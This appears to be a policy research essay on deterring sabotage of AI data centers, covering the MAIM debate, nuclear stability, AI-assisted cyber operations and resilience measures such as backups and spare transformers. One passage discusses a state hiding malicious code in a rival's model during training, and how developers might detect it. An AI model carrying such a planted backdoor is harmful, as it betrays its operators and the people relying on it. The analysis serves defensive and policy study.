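If any one success counts as the intended effect, these probabilities can be used as E, the chance that the reply has its intended effect, in the condition for deterrence by punishment. With the earlier estimates of 0.7 for attribution and 0.5 for will, the threatened harm has to be about 3.4 times the attacker's gain if E is 0.83, and about 6.8 times if E is 0.42.

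The attacker has to estimate E without knowing how many footholds it has missed. If it finds and removes three, it can't tell whether there were three or ten. A cautious government should assume that some remain, as the discovery of Silent Train suggests, but an optimistic one could treat the three it found as proof that its search worked.

### Replies outside cyberspace

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr attributes the nuclear peace of the Cold War to guaranteed retaliation. For the AI era, he recommends preserving the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. Having a range of tools largely ensures that the victim could still retaliate after a cyberattack on a data center, because the attack would leave its treasury, ships and missiles intact.

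Sanctions need only legal authority, officials and trade worth restricting, and the United States has shown after past cyberattacks that it will impose them. But they work slowly, and China could respond by restricting rare-earth exports again.

Conventional forces would survive an attack on a data center but might not survive a wider war. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific. He argues that the United States could protect its ability to strike back there as it protects its nuclear forces, by using submarines, mobile launchers and bombers that an enemy can't easily find. A larger problem is that Beijing knows bombing Chinese territory would be far out of proportion to a two-week outage with no deaths.

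Nuclear forces are the most likely to survive a first attack, but they are also the hardest to credibly threaten to use over a data center. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the stakes can prevail even if its army is weaker. Few leaders would accept any added risk of nuclear war over the loss of ten days of computing.

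An attacker therefore can't disarm the United States or China by attacking their computing. At most, it could prevent them from retaliating with a cyberattack, which may be the only proportionate military response to a temporary outage. The victim would then have to choose between sanctions, which might be too weak, and physical force, which might be too dangerous.

### Could AI take away a nuclear second strike?

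Some writers expect advanced AI to let one state destroy or block another's nuclear forces. If they are right, even the most secure form of retaliation might not last. Fearon disagrees, and applies his argument to AI systems ranging from current models to hypothetical ones far beyond human ability.

He argues that AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defense against them.

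A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, so even an extremely capable AI would have little basis for estimating its chance of success. The defender could make the problem harder by using decoys or by moving weapons at random, since no intelligence can predict random moves it has no information about. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 independently hidden weapons would have only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

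A cyberattack on the systems that command nuclear weapons could disable many weapons at once, like the common fix in the foothold example. But Fearon argues that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons physically or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Nuclear states can also isolate their command systems more strictly from other networks.

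Missile defense faces similar obstacles. The enemy can use missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or deliver bombs without missiles, such as by smuggling them. Fearon thinks only something like mass mind control could rule out every alternative.

The best reply is that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, regardless of what it can actually do, as Karl Mueller argues in the same volume. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns there that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent. Fearon partly agrees, accepting that AI could weaken second strikes until states changed how they deploy their forces, and that mutual fear of a first strike could be dangerous in an intense crisis.

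Fearon is more convincing than his critics about capability, since his argument requires only that a few weapons survive. But the critics are right that the transition is dangerous, because a government may have to act before it knows whether its fear is justified. A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI would also have a motive to attack the data centers where the rival was developing that AI.

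### When AI runs the operation

Cyber operators increasingly use AI, so AI computing facilities could be part of the force that retaliates. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models, each with its own job, to run a series of real attacks. In April, Lohn still considered a large boost to China's hacking mostly hypothetical. The UK AI Security Institute's results for OpenAI's models suggest that it is now much less hypothetical.

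Running such an operation takes very little of a frontier site's capacity. The median cost in the British tests was $168 for OpenAI's newest model. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, Colossus 2 produces computing worth about $53 million a day. A thousand operations would use about 0.3 percent of that day's computing. Real operations against alert defenders might cost a hundred times as much, but a thousand of them would still use less than a third of it.

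An attacker can also use computing outside its own country. The attacker in Lohn's example used models made by the American company Anthropic. Blaze Media's *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column, cites a Google finding that a hacking group linked to China ran AI tools on its victims' computers. A government could not rely on an adversary's AI service in wartime, but it could run a downloadable model on almost any suitable chips, although that model would be several months behind the best.

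A facility matters more to retaliation if the best model for cyber operations exists only there. At a House hearing in June 2026, the chairman said that the developer of the most advanced model had judged it too dangerous to release and had shared it with roughly 50 large companies (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). If a government planned to retaliate with a model like that, and the only usable copies were at one or two facilities, an attack on those facilities could delay the retaliation. Silent corruption might be worse, because the model could seem to work until the government needed it.

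The owner can remove most of this weakness cheaply by keeping a working copy at another site, with enough chips and trained staff to use it. A government that did so would lose little of its immediate ability to retaliate if a frontier site closed. It would lose more in a conflict lasting many months, because it needs large facilities to train better models and to search its own networks for intruders. AI sites therefore resemble weapons factories more than missile silos, and a state would have more reason to attack them first if it expected a long war.

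However, a rival may not know about the spare copy and could attack because it mistakenly believes this will disarm its opponent. The victim might then see the outage as preparation for something larger and react more strongly than it would to an attack on a business. A commercial site used for military cyber operations could also lose its legal protection in wartime, because running cyberattacks for an army contributes to military operations much more directly than answering customers' questions does.

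## Can the threat of cyberattack hold back a rival's AI project?

A government that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it, hoping that the rival will hold back. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a strategy based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their critics mostly accept that states could sabotage each other's projects, but doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. That doubt is strongest for cyberattacks, because an operator with clean backups usually recovers within two weeks.

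### The argument for MAIM

A superintelligence is an AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state with sole control of one could develop weapons that leave its rivals helpless, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. If every government expects this, they argue, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

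Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, treat an "intelligence recursion" as the clearest case for sabotage. They define it as fully autonomous AI research, unlike today's AI-assisted research. Once a country's AI systems were designing their own successors, a lead of a few months could become very large. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would give other states time to interfere.

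Hendrycks and colleagues list measures that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally kinetic attacks on data centers. MIRI points out that the most severe measures also include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether a milder attack is enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable because frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced hardware for months or years. These are reasons to think that a state could bomb a project, steal from it or deprive it of parts, but they don't show that a cyberattack could keep a data center closed.

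Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), distinguishes between MAIM as a prediction and MAIM as a recommendation. The prediction is that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival that races ahead. The recommendation is that they should make this arrangement more stable by discussing red lines, letting each other monitor AI projects and agreeing on ways to verify what they see. A state could accept the prediction and still think the arrangement too dangerous to encourage.

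### Would a delay be enough to deter?

In MIRI's critique, David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, which triggers an attack when crossed. The rival must be unable to reach the dangerous outcome without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both must know where it is. The side making the threat must also be credibly able and credibly willing to carry it out. The rival must expect to lose more than it gains by crossing the line, and must take such losses and gains into account when it decides.

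He doubts that sabotage can meet the capability condition. After an attack on a training run, developers can return to the last good checkpoint, so they lose time but keep the project. In tabletop exercises, he often saw the people playing the American and Chinese governments covertly sabotage each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. At the time of writing, he had not seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or missile strikes halt AI development in an exercise. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the organizers assume about recovery.

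A threat of delay seems too weak to stop a government that believes its survival is at stake. MIRI therefore expects a state that relies on MAIM to end up threatening wider punishment, which would be more likely to start a war.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that even a believable threat may not deter a state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting an AI program is essentially as bad for a state as suffering a MAIM attack, because it loses the program either way, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

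A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Let V be the value to a state of finishing its project on time, p the chance that sabotage ends the project for good, and d the share of its value lost if sabotage only delays it. Let K be the further costs of continuing, including any punishment, and H the value of halting. The state continues if:

(1 − p)(1 − d)V − K > H

If halting is worth nothing and continuing has no further costs, both H and K are zero. The threatened state should then continue unless the sabotage is certain to destroy the project or make it worthless, which is the RAND objection. To get around it, the threatening state has to make continuing more expensive, which raises K, or offer something in return for halting, which raises H.

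The table uses made-up values, with V set at 100.

| Threat | p | d | K | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attack, short outage | 0 | 0.02 | 5 | 93 |
| Damage to heavy equipment, outage of many months | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 44 |
| The same damage, plus wider punishment | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50 | 4 |

If an attack would cause only a short outage, halting is the better choice only if it is worth more than 93. A promise that the rival will halt too could be worth that much to a government that mainly fears coming second. Delaney thinks that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. In that case, the promise would be the main reason to halt, and the threat of a cyberattack would add little.

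The RAND objection is weaker for projects that haven't begun. A government that expects sabotage can avoid the cost of a new site by not building it, but the roughly $36 billion already spent on Colossus 2 can't be recovered. A threat may therefore deter investors from funding the next site more easily than it stops work at an existing one.

The harm a delay does also depends on how much a state gains by finishing second. If the first state to finish takes everything, a delay does the leading state almost no harm unless it lasts longer than that state's lead, in which case the state loses almost everything. A ten-day outage would then matter only in a very close race. If finishing second is nearly as good as finishing first, even a long delay does limited harm, but the state also has less reason to race.

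MIRI notes in MAIM's favor that governments tend to dislike risk, so a government might abandon a project that would probably fail, even if the possible gains were enormous. But a series of short outages would not make failure that likely.

### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics have judged MAIM as a threat of retaliation, when it is a threat of preemption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that a state that acts first doesn't need a second strike, and that sabotage can deter a rival from racing even if the rival never learns who was responsible.

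In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They judged four of them missing for MAIM and the other three doubtful. The table's last column compares each condition with the reply.

| Condition in nuclear deterrence | Verdict for MAIM | Does preemption still need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing | Yes, at least roughly |
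| The threat is visible in time | Missing | Yes, the saboteur has to see the rival's progress |
| Clear attribution | Missing | Not to cause a delay, but a warning needs a known sender |
| Forces survive a first strike | Doubtful | No, though hidden access has to last until the saboteur needs it |
| The strike almost certainly succeeds | Doubtful | Yes |
| States are unlikely to lose control of the weapons | Doubtful | No, the risk of losing control of AI is a reason for sabotage |
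| Both sides understand the situation | Missing | Yes |

The reply therefore answers the objection about second strikes, but only part of the objection about attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to communicate growing discomfort and show that the saboteur will go further. The victim has to know who is sending that message before it can negotiate. It may not recognize the sabotage at all, since the largest training runs already stop many times a day because of ordinary faults. A state that wanted to send a warning would have to claim the attack, and would then risk retaliation that it might have avoided by staying anonymous.

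How long an outage lasts is also more important for preemption, because preemptive sabotage has to stop the project or delay it long enough to matter. Nuclear retaliation deters through the pain an attacker expects, so it doesn't have to stop the attack that provoked it. The Iranian case is discouraging, since analysts still disagree about whether Stuxnet significantly delayed the enrichment program, and in June 2025 the United States bombed the plant that Stuxnet had attacked.

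If a recursion would otherwise take six months, near the short end of the range that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a total of 28 days of downtime from repeated software attacks would extend it to about seven. That much downtime is at the upper end of the likely range against a competent developer, which might lose less time if it could move the work elsewhere. An extra month could be valuable in a crisis (the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days), but only if the two governments used it to reach an agreement or the saboteur had a stronger measure ready.

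Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would have three benefits even against a rival that raced at all costs. The rival might choose safer methods if it knew that a recursion was especially likely to provoke sabotage. It would have to divert money from research to protection. And if it ignored every warning and protected its project, other states would have better evidence of its intentions.

The steering effect is the most persuasive of these benefits because the rival doesn't have to give up its project. The threat of a ten-day outage might be enough to make a developer choose a safer method that is only slightly slower. But if the developer expected a recursion to bring superintelligence a year earlier, it could accept several such outages and still finish far ahead. Steering also works only if the saboteur can tell from outside which method the developer is using.

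Protection against a short outage wouldn't divert much money, because a developer needs good backups and practiced staff against criminals and accidents anyway. Protecting a site against physical damage would roughly double its cost, because it would need duplicate power, cooling and chips. The threat of cyberattack would therefore impose heavy costs only if the rival also feared attacks that broke equipment.

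Evidence about intentions is weaker still. A company worried about criminals may take the same precautions as one preparing a bid for dominance, so a foreign government would struggle to tell the two companies apart.

One kind of cyberattack could do lasting harm without a long outage. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American model during training, or only claim to have done so. The United States might then distrust its own AI in sensitive military work, where a decisive advantage would have to come from. A false claim would take almost no effort to make, and American developers could spend months looking for a flaw that didn't exist. But to be believed, China would have to show some evidence of access, which would help the developer find the intruder. Developers could also compare the suspect model with an earlier one or train another under stricter controls.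 The threat might slow military use of a model for longer than it slowed the research behind it.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

Sabotage can provoke retaliation whether or not MAIM depends on that retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney argue that an American threat of severe retaliation might therefore deter China from attacking, because China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by committing to retaliate and by keeping the state of its AI projects secret.

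Whether such a threat would stop a saboteur depends on how much the saboteur expects to gain. Suppose a government values avoiding its rival's dominance at 1,000, and a ten-day outage lowers the chance of that dominance by one percentage point, so the attack is worth 10. If the government thinks there is a 0.21 chance that the rival will identify it, retaliate and succeed, as in the earlier example of punishment, a threatened loss of 48 is enough to deter it. A much longer outage that lowered the chance of dominance by 30 points would be worth 300, and the threatened loss would have to exceed 1,400.

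Quick recovery thus weakens MAIM by reducing both the harm that the racing state fears and the other state's reason to risk an attack. A state that believed a rival was about to gain permanent dominance would accept great risks, but it would want a weapon that could end the rival's project rather than delay it.

Both sides of the debate appeal to American nuclear policy. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as a reason for China to fear a nuclear response to a cyberattack on an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings by American generals to argue that vague threats can deter, and add that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The absence of such an attack is weak evidence of deterrence, since a state may be saving its access for a war, as Volt Typhoon's long presence in American utilities suggests.

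International norms also make some attacks easier to threaten than others. Most countries regard training a large model as legitimate and a missile strike on a data center as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney think these views would have to change before MAIM could work. The RAND critics go further and call the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, so sabotaging it would be self-defense. They expect norms to adapt, as they did after the invention of nuclear weapons.

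Cyberattacks need less of this adaptation. Delaney regards them as already normal between states, unlike physical strikes on civilian AI projects. A government could therefore threaten cyberattacks more credibly than physical strikes, which are more likely to stop a project but could start a war.

The number of targets is another difficulty. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This overstates the task if the attacker only wants to interrupt one company's recursion, which might depend on a few large sites. The objection is stronger if the attacker wants to hold back a whole country, because the leading American developers are so close in capability that if one were stopped, another could continue the work.

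### Knowing when to attack

A saboteur who can cause only a short outage has to time it well. An attack during routine training would use up a way in that might not work again, and an attack after the rival had succeeded would be too late. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence unnoticed could use it to block the attack, so MAIM gives each side an incentive to move quickly and hide its progress.

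MIRI considers the lack of clear red lines MAIM's main problem. A recursion is a late point to intervene, because AI systems that write ordinary software can quickly be used for AI research. Automation also arrives gradually, and METR already attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's own AI. A developer could automate a little more of its research each month without taking a step large enough to justify an attack.

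Critics and defenders of MAIM disagree about how precise a red line must be. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work through deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would cause a NATO country to shoot one down, and that uncertainty probably makes it more careful. The comparison only partly supports MAIM, because both sides can track an aircraft by radar but have no comparable way to tell how far an AI company has automated its research.

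Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies and satellites can count chips and data centers but may miss a new algorithm or training method. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the Chinese company had built it with far fewer resources than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts and at many sites, and spying on a rival's project can look like an attempt to steal it.

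A government might mistake a rival's stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the rival was only expanding its ordinary cloud services, or it might overlook a real breakthrough. Arnold fears that each side would attack early because it expected the other to do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that the race creates the motive for sabotage, but publicly adopting MAIM would also give each government a reason to prepare an attack and to expect one.

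A mistaken attack does less harm if the outage is short. If a government disables a data center by mistake and it is running again ten days later, the government can apologize or deny responsibility, and neither side has lost anything irreplaceable. Apology and denial are much harder after a mistaken missile strike. But Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs attacks that are both mild enough to use on uncertain evidence and severe enough to stop a project, and cyberattacks on software are not severe enough.

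More information would help a state with timing, but it may be hard to get. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the government making the threat couldn't yet monitor whether a rival had crossed the line that would trigger an attack. MIRI proposes earlier limits that outsiders could monitor more easily, such as restrictions on making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers. Those limits would also restrict many harmless uses of AI.

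### A 25 percent estimate

Delaney turns the debate into a forecast for a scenario in which the United States leads in AI and China considers sabotage. The forecast is the product of three personal probability estimates, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70% |
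| China then takes actions that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

The main argument for the first premise is that China has the motive and the spies to follow American progress closely. But Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralize every nuclear weapon. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, found that Chinese experts mostly saw the competition as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching.

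China would be willing to attack largely because of distrust, since no American promise could bind a future United States that had nothing left to fear. But China might hold back because it expected escalation, or because it hoped to steal or copy the leading model soon enough that it didn't need to attack. Delaney expects American voters to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning an AI race. The United States might still continue its AI project because its leaders thought China was bluffing, or because backing down looked weak.

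Under Delaney's definitions, 25 percent is the chance that China delays AI development by at least six months and the United States then backs down. Delaney presents it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but the second premise already includes that delay, so the first two premises alone give a 42 percent chance of one. The 25 percent also leaves out the possibility that the United States never races because it expects sabotage, which Delaney discusses separately.

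Small changes in the judgments change the result substantially. Raising each probability by ten percentage points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 percent. The estimate is useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

The estimate is also a poor guide to cyberattacks alone, because its second premise covers everything from cyberattacks to assassinations, missiles and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. A six-month delay would be hard to cause through software, even with repeated attacks. If China had a 15 percent chance of causing one by cyberattack, and the other probabilities stayed the same, the result would fall to about 6 percent. That 15 percent is illustrative, but almost any plausible figure for cyberattacks alone would be well below 60 percent. The third premise would probably become less likely too, because the United States has little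 reason to back down over outages it can repair.

### Sabotage as a habit

States may sabotage each other without deterring each other. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the model predicts that both countries will choose sabotage.

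An example with invented payoffs shows why. The first number in each cell is the American result, and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both countries sabotage and get 2 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

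In the basic game, each country sabotages the other no matter what the other does, much like the players in MIRI's tabletop exercises. This supports MAIM's prediction that states will attack each other's projects, but it undermines the idea that the threat of attack restrains them. A threat can change a rival's behavior only if the rival can avoid the attack by complying.

Cooperation can be possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because each player can punish the other later. With these payoffs, both countries could sustain cooperation if they valued the next round at least half as much as the current one. Root nonetheless finds that repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the AI race less stable. One likely reason repeated play does so is that a country expecting to win outright doesn't have to worry about later rounds. Adding shared dangers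 to the game, such as misuse or loss of control, can create conditions for countries to cooperate on limiting the spread of AI.

Short outages could weaken the dilemma. Sabotage beats cooperation in the example because it raises the attacker's payoff by 1. If an attack delayed the rival by only a few days and used up valuable access to the rival's systems, the attacker might get 2.9 instead of 4 when the rival cooperated. Each country would then do better to cooperate if it expected the other to, even without any threat. Resilience might therefore reduce sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this possibility into an alternative to restricting rivals.

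### The proposal to rehearse an intervention

Most writers on MAIM imagine China sabotaging an American project, but American policy debate also includes the reverse case. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government rehearse a crisis in which it has to decide whether, when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. The lead author, Jacob Stokes, wants agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to take part in such planning and to consider what intelligence would justify aggressive measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

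The options resemble the MAIM ladder. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that missiles and bombs would be the last and most dangerous option. Stokes's view of cyberattacks fits the mild public responses to most past ones. It also fits the idea that governments find short, repairable outages easier to tolerate, though such outages are a poor way to stop a project because they are short and repairable.

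CNAS is more skeptical than Hendrycks and colleagues about what AGI would bring. It argues that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, which might take a long time or fail. It also finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not yet the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. Both points weaken the case for attacking early. Governments could still plan for an intervention, since they often prepare for actions they hope never to take.

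The Chinese reaction shows how other governments may read such plans. In September, *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called the idea of strikes between nuclear powers a dangerous delusion and likened it to terrorism. It treated the think tank's closeness to official Washington as a reason to take the proposal seriously. Chinese planners could easily do the same and prepare for an attack that the American government had only studied.

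The reaction is also relevant to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that deterrence can lead to cooperation. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The commentary calls for more international cooperation on AI, but as an alternative to threats. One newspaper's response isn't enough to show how Beijing would behave under real pressure, but it gives no sign that talk of sabotage makes China more willing to open its AI projects to inspection.

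A useful exercise for a cyber operation would have to continue past the attack. Players would need to decide what to do if the Chinese data center was running again ten days later, its operators had fixed the weakness the attack used, and Beijing suspected the United States. They could attack again with less effect, offer a deal, accept the Chinese project or consider bombing it. If the players would choose bombing, American leaders should know that before they authorize the cyberattack.

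## Does making facilities harder to disrupt prevent attacks or provoke worse ones?

If an operator can restore its site within days, a rival gains little by closing it with a cyberattack. But a rival that badly wants the site closed may consider missiles instead. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the kind of protection, because backups and bunkers guard against different attacks and look different to other countries.

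### What each measure buys

The savings in this table are rough judgments based on past attacks, fires and equipment lead times.

| Measure | Likely saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | Prevents the loss of a training run and weeks of rebuilding records | Very low |
| Separate control networks for power and cooling | Keeps the site running if attackers enter only its office systems | Low in a new building, higher in an old one |
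| Spare transformers and other large parts | Cuts a repair from six months or more to perhaps several weeks | Low compared with the price of the site |
| Rehearsed recovery | Several days | Computing time during the rehearsal |
| Reserve capacity | Most of the delay to urgent work | High if the chips sit idle |
| Training spread over several sites | Lets a run continue at reduced speed | Extra infrastructure and slower training |
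| Dispersal of facilities | Limits the share of capacity lost in one strike | Extra infrastructure at every site |
| Burial | Prevents much of the damage from drones and missiles, but not from software | Very high |

Offline backups are the best value for money. No computer on the main network can reach them, so an attacker who controls the network cannot erase them. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte a month, a developer would pay $560 a month to store a 28-terabyte checkpoint. Staff also have to keep the copy disconnected, guard it against theft and regularly test that it loads.

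Separate control networks stop an intruder in the office systems from reaching the pumps and breakers. Saudi Aramco kept producing oil through the 2012 attack for this reason. Separation is harder in older buildings, where suppliers often maintain equipment remotely. They would have to send technicians instead. Separation also doesn't help if the attacker gets in through the supplier.

A spare transformer could save far more time than any other single purchase. If one costs $10 million, it would pay for itself by preventing less than five hours of complete shutdown, based on the earlier estimate of $53 million a day for Colossus 2's computing. A large site has several transformers, and losing one might stop only some of its buildings, but a spare would still cost little compared with the losses from waiting two years for a replacement.

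Reserve capacity is much more expensive if the chips sit idle. By the same estimate, leaving 10 percent of Colossus 2 unused would cost almost $2 billion a year, as much as closing the whole site for 36 days. Russia's order that commercial data centers set aside 10 percent of their capacity would therefore be expensive for an AI developer. The developer could avoid most of this cost by running experiments on the reserved chips and stopping them in an emergency.

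Taking one-twentieth of Colossus 2 out of service for a one-day rehearsal would cost about $2.7 million in computing. With a 10 percent chance of a serious outage each year, an annual rehearsal would be worth the money if it shortened that outage by at least half a day. The rehearsal should also cover losses larger than the operator expects, which Yandex's practice for losing a single data center did not.

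#### Several sites

A developer that spreads its training over several sites can keep working when one closes. But each site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling, and splitting a cluster can reduce its performance (The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

Spreading computing across several sites doesn't necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose each site has a 10 percent chance of a successful attack in a given year. A developer with one site has a 10 percent chance of losing all its capacity. With five equal sites that fail independently, it has a 41 percent chance of losing at least one but only a one-in-100,000 chance of losing all five. The average loss is 10 percent of capacity in both cases.

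That independence is realistic for a fire but may not hold for a cyberattack. If all five sites use the same management software, an attacker who takes control of it could stop all five, however far apart they are. To get the full benefit of dispersal, the developer would need separate logins and management systems at each site, which would make the sites harder to run as one cluster.

#### Burial

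The original MAIM proposal estimates that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that a leading project would cost several hundred billion dollars. The proposal recommends that states leave their data centers exposed, so there was a reason to emphasize the difficulty. But removing a gigawatt of heat from underground would be hard, and an operator would struggle to find room for ten times as many chips later.

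Burying a facility also doesn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees. It could make a cooling failure more dangerous, because an underground site depends entirely on pumps and fans to carry its heat to the surface.

### Plans and rules since the strikes

The most ambitious change reported since the Gulf strikes is to the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi led by the Emirati company G42. In Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, four people familiar with the plans said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast.

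The first phase, a 1-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE, is going ahead near an air base that hosts American troops, with some added protection against aerial attack. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review. EnterpriseAM reported in late October that the wider revision was not final. The extra cost and likely delay are not public.

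Judging by one local price, a project the size of Stargate UAE could afford a second power supply. The UAE is building a 1-gigawatt gas plant to supply data centers at a cost of $980 million, according to The National. That is about 3 percent of Stargate UAE's $30 billion price. The earlier estimate that full duplication would double a site's cost is mainly due to the chips.

Defenses against air attack range from fairly cheap nets and jammers to missile interceptors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that hardening makes the economics of building in the Gulf more uncertain. He opposed putting American AI data centers there even before the war, but his financial point doesn't depend on that view. Spending on interceptors reduces an operator's return, and customers can choose a site in a safer country.

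Most of the Emirati plan responds to drones and missiles. Concrete, interceptors and distance between buildings do little against a cyberattack. Backup power and cooling help against both kinds of attack, as long as an attacker can't switch off the backups through the same controls as the main systems.

Governments have mostly written rules for data centers in general rather than for AI training:

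- **United States:** The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work, and the cyber strategy of March 2026 lists data centers among the infrastructure to harden. Neither document requires a commercial AI developer to recover within a set time, although American Security Project calls continuity of computing a national security priority.
- **European Union:** Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to set recovery targets and test their backups. It also puts their most important cloud suppliers under direct supervision. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, but it doesn't set a recovery time.
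- **China:** Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. An older program that steers data centers to inland provinces, including the Horinger area, also spreads them out, though its main purpose is to use cheap land and power.

European banks therefore have stronger legal reasons than frontier model developers to plan for an outage. A bank's recovery plan protects its payments and accounts but would not help restart a training run at the same cloud company.

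### The case for resilience

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the ways to prevent attacks on AI development into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" (denial) makes an attack less likely to succeed, "threaten and respond" (punishment) worsens the consequences for the attacker, and "reassure and reward" (positive incentives) makes not attacking more attractive.

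Protection works without a credible threat to retaliate, but the owner has to pay for it in advance. Mueller adds that an incomplete defense may be worth little, because the attacker can target whatever remains weak. If an operator bought spare transformers but no spare chillers, the attacker might just target the chillers instead.

Protection also deters less when an attacker gives up little by attacking. Suppose an attacker values each day of outage at 1 and has an even chance of success. An attack that would shut a site down for 100 days has an expected value of 50. If backups and spare parts cut the outage to ten days, the expected value falls to 5, and an attacker that would have to give up access worth 8 should save that access for something else. But an attack that used resources worth only 0.1 would be worth trying even with a 2 percent chance of causing the ten-day outage, because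 its expected value would be 0.2.

Resilience should therefore discourage a state from using up a rare capability on a data center, but it won't stop attackers from making frequent, low-effort attempts. AI is making such attempts easier, but they matter less if the operator can recover from the few that succeed.

The "preempt" half of Mueller's first approach includes attacking a rival's offensive capabilities before the rival can use them, which could start the conflict it aims to avoid. A government could get the protection of backups and spare parts without adopting preemption.

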